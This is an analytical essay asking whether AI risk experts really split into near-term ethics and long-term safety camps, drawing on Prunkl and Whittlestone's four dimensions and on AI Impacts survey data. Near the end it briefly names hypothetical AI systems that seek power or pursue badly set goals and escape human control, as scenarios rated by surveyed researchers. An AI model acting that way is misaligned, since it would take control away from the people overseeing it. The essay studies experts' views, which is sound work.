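# Near-term and long-term AI risk: do experts' views really divide that way?

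## The two camps and the four questions their names run together

Commentators usually sort people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into two camps. The near-term camp, often called the AI ethics community, consists of researchers and advocates who prioritize harms from AI systems already in use or about to be, such as biased decisions, misinformation, lost jobs and lost privacy. The long-term camp, or AI safety community, prioritizes risks from much more advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. Whether experts' opinions really divide along that line is an empirical question, which the camps' names don't settle.

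In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, doubted that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe the disagreement well. They argued that the labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, and how far off, how certain and how extreme its effects are. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be sixteen combinations, and the two labels cover two of them.

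The daily work of the two camps does look different. The near-term camp studies software that already affects people. Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* gives two widely publicised cases: racial bias in algorithms that rate prisoners for parole, and data breaches in a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in the United Kingdom. Much of the long-term camp's work concerns systems more capable than any now in use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that its existing measurements are enough to assure the safety of current chatbots. It called for better ways to measure whether future systems, used in unforeseeable high-stakes settings, would tend towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend.

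Three terms recur throughout the debate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. AI is one of several possible sources; *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* lists asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* describes a system that could do "most or all of the tasks humans could do". High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a stricter term from surveys by the research group AI Impacts, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

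### How the labels arose

Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an early definition of the two terms. Short-term AI policy deals with issues society already faces, such as liability for driverless cars, relatively small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy deals with issues that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced, such as the safety of superintelligent systems or the geopolitical instability they might cause. Brundage called the distinction "not very solid", noting that advanced AI might arrive sooner than most people expected and that the worst economic effects might take longer to appear than the safety problems. He kept the distinction because it matched a common view at the time that human-level AI was unlikely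 in the very near term.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. A person can hold both views, since neither demands all the attention, and Baum said that some experts do.

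He traced the futurists to the first decades of AI research, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned of self-improving machines that would leave human intelligence far behind. After the early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems built for a single domain, and the presentist camp grew out of that work. Two developments then intensified the dispute. Deep learning produced a rush of real applications and also made bold projections more plausible, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led more people to take the futurists seriously. A backlash followed, including the charge that long-term worries distract from present ones.

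People within each of Baum's factions have different concerns. Some futurists want to build human-level general AI because they consider it the grandest goal in their science. Others argue that if future lives count as much as present ones, anything that could redirect civilisation deserves attention, even if it is improbable and centuries away. The presentists include researchers who consider long-term AI untestable and bad for their respectability, and who may regard the social effects of their own systems as someone else's job. They also include Kate Crawford of Microsoft, whose complaint was about social effects. Baum proposed regrouping everyone by whether they develop AI for its intellectual merit or for the benefit of society, which would split both factions. He was well placed to describe the two sides, having read, observed and dealt with both, but his descriptions are impressions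 and he did not count how many people held each view.

A year later, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities", one focused on immediate or imminent challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on less certain concerns such as AI that develops broad superhuman capabilities. They thought it was a mistake to see the two as disconnected. Policies and collaborations set up now could change long-term outcomes, so the long-term camp has reason to watch the near term, and the near-term camp could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra (2023) still described ethics and regulatory communities that struggled to "think two thoughts at the same time".

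Before Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote, Brundage, Baum, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh all had reservations about the division, mainly arguing that the camps ought to cooperate or that the boundary might shift. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued instead that there is more than one boundary.

### Four dimensions

They began by collecting passages in which authors explain "near-term" and "long-term", and found that the two halves of a definition often use different criteria. Brundage's short-term issues, for example, are those whose effects society faces now, while his long-term issues are those that involve much more advanced AI. Edward Parson and colleagues (2019) defined the near end by applications that touch existing legal, political or social concerns, and the far end by "the existential risks of extreme AI advances", which adds severity as a criterion. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's immediate challenges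 involve "fairly clear players and parameters", so their criterion is how well people understand the problem. Baum comes closest to consistency, since he separates the two factions by the kind of AI that each thinks deserves attention.

The mismatch matters because an issue can fit neither definition. Suppose a hiring algorithm in use today slowly traps one group at the bottom of the labour market for generations. The algorithm is not advanced AI, so the case fails Brundage's test for a long-term issue, but society is not grappling today with the harm to later generations.

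Prunkl and Whittlestone found four dimensions beneath the usage:

- Capabilities: whether attention goes to current AI systems or to much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether attention goes to immediate effects on society or to effects far in the future.
- Certainty: whether attention goes to well-understood issues or to uncertain and speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether attention goes to impacts of every scale or mainly to very large ones.

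Each of these questions has answers between the two extremes. AI can become much more capable without approaching AGI, and current trends will develop in particular industries over the next five or ten years, well after this year's harms but long before the next century's. The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative makes a practical case for working on this middle period, which fits neither the near-term nor the long-term label. It argues that research on existing harms tends to react to mistakes after they happen, while worries about human-level AI are too abstract to guide decisions now. Looking five to fifteen years ahead might catch problems that are concrete enough to prepare for but not yet entrenched.

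Prunkl and Whittlestone then divide the four dimensions into two pairs. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, and each is a possible reading of "near" and "long". Certainty and extremity do not concern time directly, and Prunkl and Whittlestone see them as motives for choosing to work on one thing over another. The funder Open Philanthropy gave a motive of extremity when it said it was interested in advanced AI because, other things equal, it prefers to work on developments that would affect more people and affect them more deeply. The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave a motive of certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot, and asked how anyone could work on such a problem productively.

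The two motives conflict because the most extreme outcomes are usually among the least certain, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the divide. People also differ in their values, for instance over whether we have special obligations to people alive now, or whether the worst-off should come first. Someone who puts the worst-off first will probably work on fairness whatever they think about speculative risks. And people disagree about facts, such as how fast AI will progress and whether work done today can influence systems that do not yet exist. So two researchers may agree on what people should work on first without sharing the beliefs about what is true or likely that usually go with that priority.

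### Capabilities against impacts

To show the distinctions lost in these labels, Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted AI's capabilities from left to right and its impacts from bottom to top. The familiar concerns are in two of the corners. The immediate effects of current systems, such as racial bias in parole ratings, are at the bottom left. The far-reaching effects of much more advanced AI, with existential risk the standard example, are at the top right.

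The top left corner is for current systems with long-lasting effects, and the main example is inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices perpetuated by today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences, and how data-hungry applications might permanently shift norms of privacy. They place most of their own research in this region because they think others have neglected it. They put the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre, at the bottom left, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI along the top, across the whole range of capabilities. On their reading, then, an organisation that most people would call "long-term" also works on present-day AI.

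How much belongs in the top left corner is open to dispute. The Cambridge Trust & Technology Initiative suggests that biased algorithms, rising unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could combine to lock in much more extreme global inequality. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) lists five areas where AI might have very lasting effects: power and inequality, scientific progress, conflict and cooperation, the way societies form knowledge and solve problems, and the values that steer humanity's future. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, arguing that existing systems could magnify other existential risks even without AGI. It presents this argument as a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later work.

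A sceptic can fairly ask how long "lasting" is. An injustice that persists for fifty years is grave, but some in the long-term camp use the word for effects that persist for many centuries or longer, and how AI would cause those is still poorly worked out. Some researchers hold that today's systems can have lasting effects, and that position is coherent, but it is harder to say that these systems have already had many such effects.

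The bottom right corner, advanced AI with immediate effects, is relevant to people who expect advanced AI soon. For someone who expects AGI within five years, sudden mass unemployment after its arrival would belong there, and so, in one sense, would extinction. In another sense, extinction belongs at the top with the long-term effects whenever it happens, because its consequences never end. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes the general point that an existential catastrophe could occur in our own time and still rule out any later recovery. The impacts dimension therefore combines two questions, when an effect begins and how long it lasts. A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe this decade is "near-term" on the first and "long-term" on the second.

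### Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell on dates

Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that much of the disagreement over advanced AI seems to depend on whether large advances are possible soon. But a 2016 dispute shows that people can agree on when those advances might come and still disagree.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the attention that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had received and to its use of expert surveys about when human-level AI would arrive, and he ran his own survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AI researchers' association AAAI sent it on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.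 Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and his article in *MIT Technology Review* that September said that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly argued that Bostrom's case does not depend on superintelligence being imminent. Bostrom had written that the claim that a big breakthrough was at hand was "no part of the argument" of his book. He argued that superintelligence could be disastrous and that preparation should start well in advance. He even thought that the typical dates in his own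 surveys left too little probability on late arrival. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey so, by Etzioni's reasoning, he was among the unworried.

Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Bostrom had asked about it in the survey that he and Vincent Müller ran in 2012–13, where more than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, reported that Dafoe and Russell had compared the two surveys in detail and found similar results on the timing of AI. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have run a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since only a quarter had answered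 "never".

In his printed response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but said that differences over the details remained. He had conceded more in an interview with Inverse, where he called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years. So Etzioni and Russell both thought superintelligence was a long way off and accepted that it might one day be dangerous. Sorting them by their forecasts would put them in the same camp, even though they disagreed about whether a distant danger of that size justifies work now.

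### What the argument leaves open

Prunkl and Whittlestone analysed texts, comparing a small number of definitions, and placed several organisations on the plot by their own judgement. They showed that the labels are ambiguous and that other positions are possible. Because they collected no survey data, they could not determine how many experts hold any given combination of views.

They accept that the field is divided over priorities and that the four dimensions are partly linked, because a person who wants to work on the largest possible impacts may have to tackle speculative questions. The links could be strong. For example, someone who thinks only extreme outcomes are worth the effort may be led to uncertain issues, and from there to advanced AI and the far future. If most people's answers move together in this way, the two labels would describe real experts fairly well, even if the labels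 are poorly defined.

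## What survey answers would show if the division were real

Experts' views on the four dimensions could be related in three ways. Experts might form two clusters, one taking the near-term side on every dimension and the other taking the long-term side, with few people in between. They might instead fall along a single continuum from unworried to worried about advanced AI, with most somewhere in the middle. Or their views on the four dimensions might vary independently, so that knowing someone's position on one wouldn't help predict their positions on the others.

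A survey could ask experts four yes/no questions about whether researchers should give priority to much more advanced systems, to effects far in the future, to speculative issues, and to very large harms. If experts form two clusters, nearly all of them would answer yes four times or no four times, so two of the sixteen possible combinations would dominate. If their views lie on a continuum, and some questions take more worry than others to answer yes, the answers would form something like a ladder. A mildly worried expert might say yes only to very large harms, a more worried one also to advanced systems, and so on, which gives five combinations. If the four answers are independent, experts would be spread over all sixteen combinations. If each question also divides them evenly, each combination would get about 6% of them, and the two that match the camps would hold 12.5% together.

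Real answers would probably fall between these patterns. Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument does not require the answers to be completely independent. If 40% of experts matched one camp or the other on every question, that would be more than three times the share expected by chance, but most experts would still fit neither label.

### A hundred experts and two questions

Suppose a survey asks 100 experts whether advanced AI is near and whether severe harm from it is likely. The table gives two hypothetical results.

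| Advanced AI is near | Severe harm is likely | Experts in survey A | Experts in survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 5 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 5 | 25 |
| No | No | 45 | 25 |

In both surveys, 50% of experts say that advanced AI is near and 50% say that severe harm is likely, so the published percentages would be identical. But only the experts in survey A are divided into two groups. Someone who knew an expert's first answer could guess the second correctly 90 times out of 100 in survey A, but only 50 times out of 100 in survey B, which is no better than chance. The political scientist Philip Converse called this predictability "constraint". According to Coppock and Green (2022), he took weak correlations between people's answers on different policies as a sign that most of the public's political beliefs were fragmented.

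The phi coefficient measures the link between two yes/no answers. To calculate it, multiply the two counts of matching answers, subtract the product of the two counts of mixed answers, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (the yes and no totals for each question). For survey A:

phi = (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 2,000 / 2,500 = 0.8

For survey B the two products are equal, so phi is 0. A value of 1 would mean that the answers always match, and −1 that they never do. But lopsided answers limit this range. If 90 of 100 experts said that advanced AI was near and 50 said that severe harm was likely, phi could not exceed 0.33, so a low value would be weak evidence that the two answers are independent.

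Published percentages for each question cannot settle whether the two camps exist. To find out, researchers have to link each person's answers across questions. Percentages narrow the possibilities when nearly everyone agrees. If 90% say yes to each of two questions, at least 80% must have said yes to both. Even then, the percentages do not show whether the same people dissented on both questions.

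Most experts can also fall outside both camps when the correlation between answers is modest. Suppose half of all experts lean towards each camp, and each expert has a 95% chance of giving that camp's answer to any one question. The correlation between any two questions is then 0.81, and 81% of experts give one camp's answers to all four questions. If the chance is 75% instead, the correlation is 0.25 and only 32% of experts do so. These figures are invented too, but correlations of that size appear in arguments for a divide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, inferred two "world views" among AI experts from a network that linked beliefs if they correlated at 0.25 or more.

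### Telling clusters from a continuum

A high correlation between answers is evidence that they aren't independent, but it could come from either two clusters of experts or a continuum. To tell which, an analyst needs graded answers, such as ratings from 1 to 5, and has to check whether few experts fall in the middle.

Sociologists studying American politics faced the same problem. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) distinguished four signs of division: opinions are far apart, they cluster around two peaks, opinions on different issues are correlated, and opinions differ between social groups. They tested for two peaks with kurtosis, a statistic that is 0 for a bell curve and falls towards −2 as answers split into two piles. They also imagined a world in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses which extreme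 by tossing a coin. Answers to each question would be as divided as possible, but there would be no camps, because people who agreed on one issue would often disagree on the next.

Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, simulated the opposite case. They gave a population opinions on four issues, each following a bell curve, and raised the correlation between issues from 0 to 1. The spread of answers on each issue stayed the same. People's average positions across the four issues spread further apart, but no gap opened in the middle. Baldassarri and Gelman then used a standard clustering method to divide this population in two. The split ran through the densest part, and the averages of the two halves were further apart when the correlation was higher. An analyst who saw only those averages could easily mistake the halves for separate camps.

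Latent profile analysis is a more careful statistical method for sorting respondents by their pattern of answers. It models the data as a mixture of groups, each with its own typical answers and spread, and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The analyst compares models with different numbers of groups and keeps the one that fits best. But mixture models can still divide a continuum into separate groups. *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, a study of brain cells, acknowledges that its own mixture model would split a smoothly varying population of cells into several clusters.

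The opposite error, missing groups that do exist, is also common. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated populations with known groups and checked whether popular methods found them. With 160 people in two equal groups, a method called k-means detected the grouping in 22% of runs when the groups' centres were 3 units apart (a unit is roughly the ordinary spread of answers within a group) and in every run when they were 4 units apart. Mixture models succeeded at 3 units. About 20 to 30 people per group were enough, and adding more helped little. Small groups were harder to find, which matters if one of the camps makes up only a tenth of those who reply. The methods never reported groups in a population that had none, but the answers in that test were uncorrelated. A continuum of worry would make answers correlate strongly, so the test is weak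 evidence that these methods wouldn't mistake a continuum for separate camps.

No sharp line separates two groups from a continuum. Two groups can overlap so much that their combined answers have a single peak. *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, which deals with the same problem in mouse brain cells, treats the difference between distinct types and a continuum as a matter of degree.

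Surveys can also test the division by asking experts about each harm separately. If concern about one harm comes at the expense of concern about others, as the image of rival camps suggests, experts who rate extinction as a serious concern should rate bias and lost privacy lower than other experts do. If some experts are simply more worried about AI in general, they should rate all the harms higher. A survey that makes respondents rank the harms can't show this general worry, because ranking one harm higher always pushes another down.

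People's labels can also become better predictors of their views without the views becoming more closely linked to one another. Using surveys from 1972 to 2004, Baldassarri and Gelman found that Americans' views on issues had become more closely tied to their party, while the links between one issue and another stayed weak. In 2004, 85% of self-declared Republicans either did not call themselves conservative or took a non-conservative position on abortion, affirmative action or health insurance. Voters had sorted themselves into parties whose positions had moved further apart. AI researchers could similarly join the ethics or the safety community because of their training, friends or employer while holding a mixture of views. A survey would therefore have to show that researchers' answers to one question predict their answers to others, not just that the two communities differ on average.

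### The same beliefs, different priorities

The four dimensions describe priorities, meaning what someone thinks people should work on first. Two people can share beliefs about whether advanced AI is near and whether harm is likely, and still choose different work.

Suppose two researchers are each choosing between two projects for the next year. The numbers are again invented. One project will almost surely help 10,000 people. The other will cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 lives in expectation. For simplicity, both researchers count helping one person as equal to saving one life. The first researcher divides speculative estimates by ten because the evidence behind them is thin. That leaves 8,000 lives, so she chooses the project that helps 10,000 people. The second researcher doesn't reduce the estimate and works on preventing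 the catastrophe. He would switch to the other project if he divided the estimate by more than eight.

Experts on opposite sides of the division could give the same probability of an AI catastrophe, but they would disagree about whether near-term or long-term risks deserve attention first.

There are reasonable arguments for a deduction like this. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) defends the charity evaluator's preference for strong evidence over high apparent expected value. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains why someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. Neither shows that ten is the right deduction, and a deduction of five would have left the catastrophe project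 ahead.

The deduction is arguably itself a belief, in that the first researcher doubts that a year's work would cut the risk by one in 100,000. A survey could test this by asking how much the work would achieve after allowing for weak evidence. Asking about the size of the danger is more obvious, but it would miss the disagreement completely. A difference in values, such as putting the worst-off first, could produce the same result without any deduction.

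Priorities are just as poor a guide to beliefs. One group may focus on today's AI because it thinks advanced AI is far off. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that another may do so because it thinks today's problems are as serious as any that might come later. Both groups would give the same answer to a question about priorities.

### What distorts the answers

There is no complete list of experts on AI risk, so survey results depend on whom a researcher asks. Someone who recruited half the sample at a conference on algorithmic fairness and half from a fellowship in AI safety would probably find two clusters, whatever the rest of the field thought. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, and their views may be more alike than those of safety researchers in general.

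A survey could also show a division that doesn't exist if people with some combinations of views are more likely to reply. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, about 10%, which is low enough for this to happen. Suppose there are 1,000 experts whose answers to the two questions are independent, with 250 in each row of the earlier table. If 18% of those with matching answers reply, perhaps because they have a firm overall view they want to share, but only 2% of those with mixed answers do, the survey receives 45, 5, 5 and 45 replies, the same as survey A. Real differences in willingness to reply are unlikely to be so large. But the percentages on each question would still be 50%, so comparing them with the true figures for the whole field would not reveal the error.

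Question wording can bias results in either direction. DiMaggio and colleagues point out that an even split between agreement and disagreement may reflect how a question is framed, since survey designers often choose wordings that spread the answers out. If agreement always indicates worry, people who tend to agree with any statement will look consistently worried, which inflates the correlations between answers.

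Undefined terms tend to weaken correlations between answers. One respondent may take "AGI" to mean a very good office assistant, while another imagines a machine that outperforms every scientist. Field avoided some of this confusion by defining AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. If misunderstandings reversed a random tenth of the answers to each question in survey A, phi would drop from 0.8 to 0.51, even though the experts' opinions would be as divided as before.

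Summary statistics can hide a division in the data. If all 100 experts in a survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) is 5%. If 49 say 0%, two say 5% and 49 say 60%, the median is still 5%, though only two experts gave that answer.

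## Surveys that ask AI researchers for forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, asking when machines will outperform human workers and how good or bad the results will be. It ran the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. As a group, the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 10%.

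According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results appeared 21 months after the respondents answered.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance by | All occupations automatable, 50% chance by | Median probability of extinction or similar | Want more priority for AI safety research |
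|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s | no such question | 49% |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 68% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 72% |

The October 2023 wave was the largest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes it in detail and came out in a journal in October 2025, two years after they collected the answers. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random part of the sample. They also gave different respondents different wordings of the same question, which makes it possible to measure how much the wording matters.

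### Capabilities: when machines will outperform people

HLMI is defined in terms of tasks, and Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the two should arrive at about the same time. In December 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

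Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before respondents estimated when all occupations would be automated, they had to give estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate may have led them to give later dates.

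A smaller change of wording also changed the forecast dates. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

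The team also used an indirect method, asking respondents to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

These effects make it hard to sort experts by whether they think advanced AI is near. If the cut-off were 2050, the same population of researchers would fall on different sides of it depending on which of the two wordings the survey used.

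The published dates also don't show how much individuals differ. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Such a slow rise could come from researchers who are all very unsure, or from one group confident that HLMI is close and another confident that it is generations away. The individual forecasts did vary widely. For example, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

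Opinion may well have moved since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, run between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. These figures don't extend AI Impacts' series, because the sample was small and Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than HLMI. About 52% of the researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% believed this while also thinking that AGI is already here or at most five years off.

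### Extremity: how likely the worst outcomes are

The extremity dimension concerns priorities, but AI Impacts asks about a belief, namely how probable the most extreme harms are.

Nearly everyone in the 2023 wave answered two questions of this kind. In one, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, each respondent received one of three questions that mentioned extinction directly.

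| What respondents estimated, October 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Respondents rated extinction from an inability to control AI four points more probable than extinction from AI in general. It can't be more probable, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Separate groups of 661 and 1,321 people answered the two questions, so the gap could be due to chance. Or perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture.

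Adding a 100-year limit to the question only lowered the share of respondents who gave extinction at least a 10% chance from 47% to 41%. Most researchers who take extinction seriously therefore seem to think it could happen within a lifetime or so.

The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion changed less than that suggests. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in December 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version in 2023. The mean in 2024 was 18.3%. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave at least 25%.

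Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey that produced a lower figure. In it, 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI came 13 years closer, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A year later, the date came closer again and the extinction estimates rose a little. This evidence is weak because each wave consists largely of different people and more than a quarter of those who started the 2022 survey never finished it, but it does not support the idea that shorter timelines automatically lead to more fear of extreme harm.

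By contrast, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in Europe or North America, and also gave a higher median on the extinction questions (10% against 5%). This difference between groups doesn't show that the individuals who expected HLMI earliest gave the highest probabilities.

### Certainty: hope and fear in the same people

None of these questions is about whether researchers should prefer well-understood problems to speculative ones, which is what Prunkl and Whittlestone mean by certainty. The answers do show how unsure the researchers themselves are.

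In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These worried optimists made up about 33% of all respondents, and more than half of the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

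These figures matter more than most in the series because they connect two answers from the same person. Dividing respondents into those who hope and those who fear would misclassify a third of them. However, someone with no idea what will happen might spread 100% evenly over the five outcomes, which puts 20% on "extremely bad" without expressing any particular view about extinction. Some of the apparent balance may therefore only show that respondents don't know.

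Respondents also agreed on little when Grace and colleagues asked about the traits of AI systems in 2043, such as whether some would take actions to gain power. No more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any of the eleven traits.

About 61% of the researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical AI system's choices. Grace and colleagues point out that reasoning nobody can inspect might conceal anything from unjust bias to the deliberate pursuit of harm. Researchers who study discrimination in hiring and those who study loss of control can therefore both have good reason to worry about it.

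Another answer fits a divided field better. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If almost none of them were among the 47% who gave extinction a probability of at least 10%, there would be two sizeable groups, one alarmed and the other dismissive. But the 55% and the 47% could also overlap heavily, since someone can take extinction seriously and still think that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons. Grace and colleagues suspect that the respondents had the public in mind.

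### Eleven scenarios

The closest the survey comes to comparing the two camps' subjects is a question about eleven scenarios, which 1,345 respondents rated in 2023. They said how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years, from none to extreme. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the five scenarios that worried most people:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 86%
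- AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion: 79%
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%
- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations: 73%
- AI worsens economic inequality: 71%

Biased systems that make unjust situations worse, for instance by discriminating in hiring, came further down. Two scenarios describe a loss of control. In one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals gain so much power that people have less say in decisions. The remaining three scenarios were people spending less time with other humans, near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless (47%), and automation making it hard to find meaning in life. For every scenario, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

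Researchers' ranking of AI risks doesn't follow the division between the near-term and long-term camps. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, bias, a central near-term concern, came sixth, just ahead of catastrophe caused by badly set goals. The top five included both misinformation and engineered viruses, an extreme harm. The pattern was similar in December 2024, when false information again came first with 83% and the two loss-of-control scenarios got 46% and 43%.

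"Concern" mixes how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so the ratings don't show that researchers consider deepfakes worse than loss of control. Someone may be very concerned about deepfakes because they are already common, and only slightly concerned about an AI catastrophe because it seems improbable, while believing that the catastrophe would be thousands of times worse. Another person may give both scenarios the same rating, one because it is likely and the other because it would be severe. Grace and colleagues say that their results cannot separate likelihood from severity. Asking for a probability and a severity for each scenario would have distinguished the certainty dimension from the extremity dimension.

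In December 2024, 83% of respondents were concerned about false information and 46% about one of the loss-of-control scenarios. These shares add up to 129%, so if the same people rated both, as in 2023, at least 29% of respondents were concerned about both. That is nearly two-thirds of those concerned about that loss-of-control scenario.

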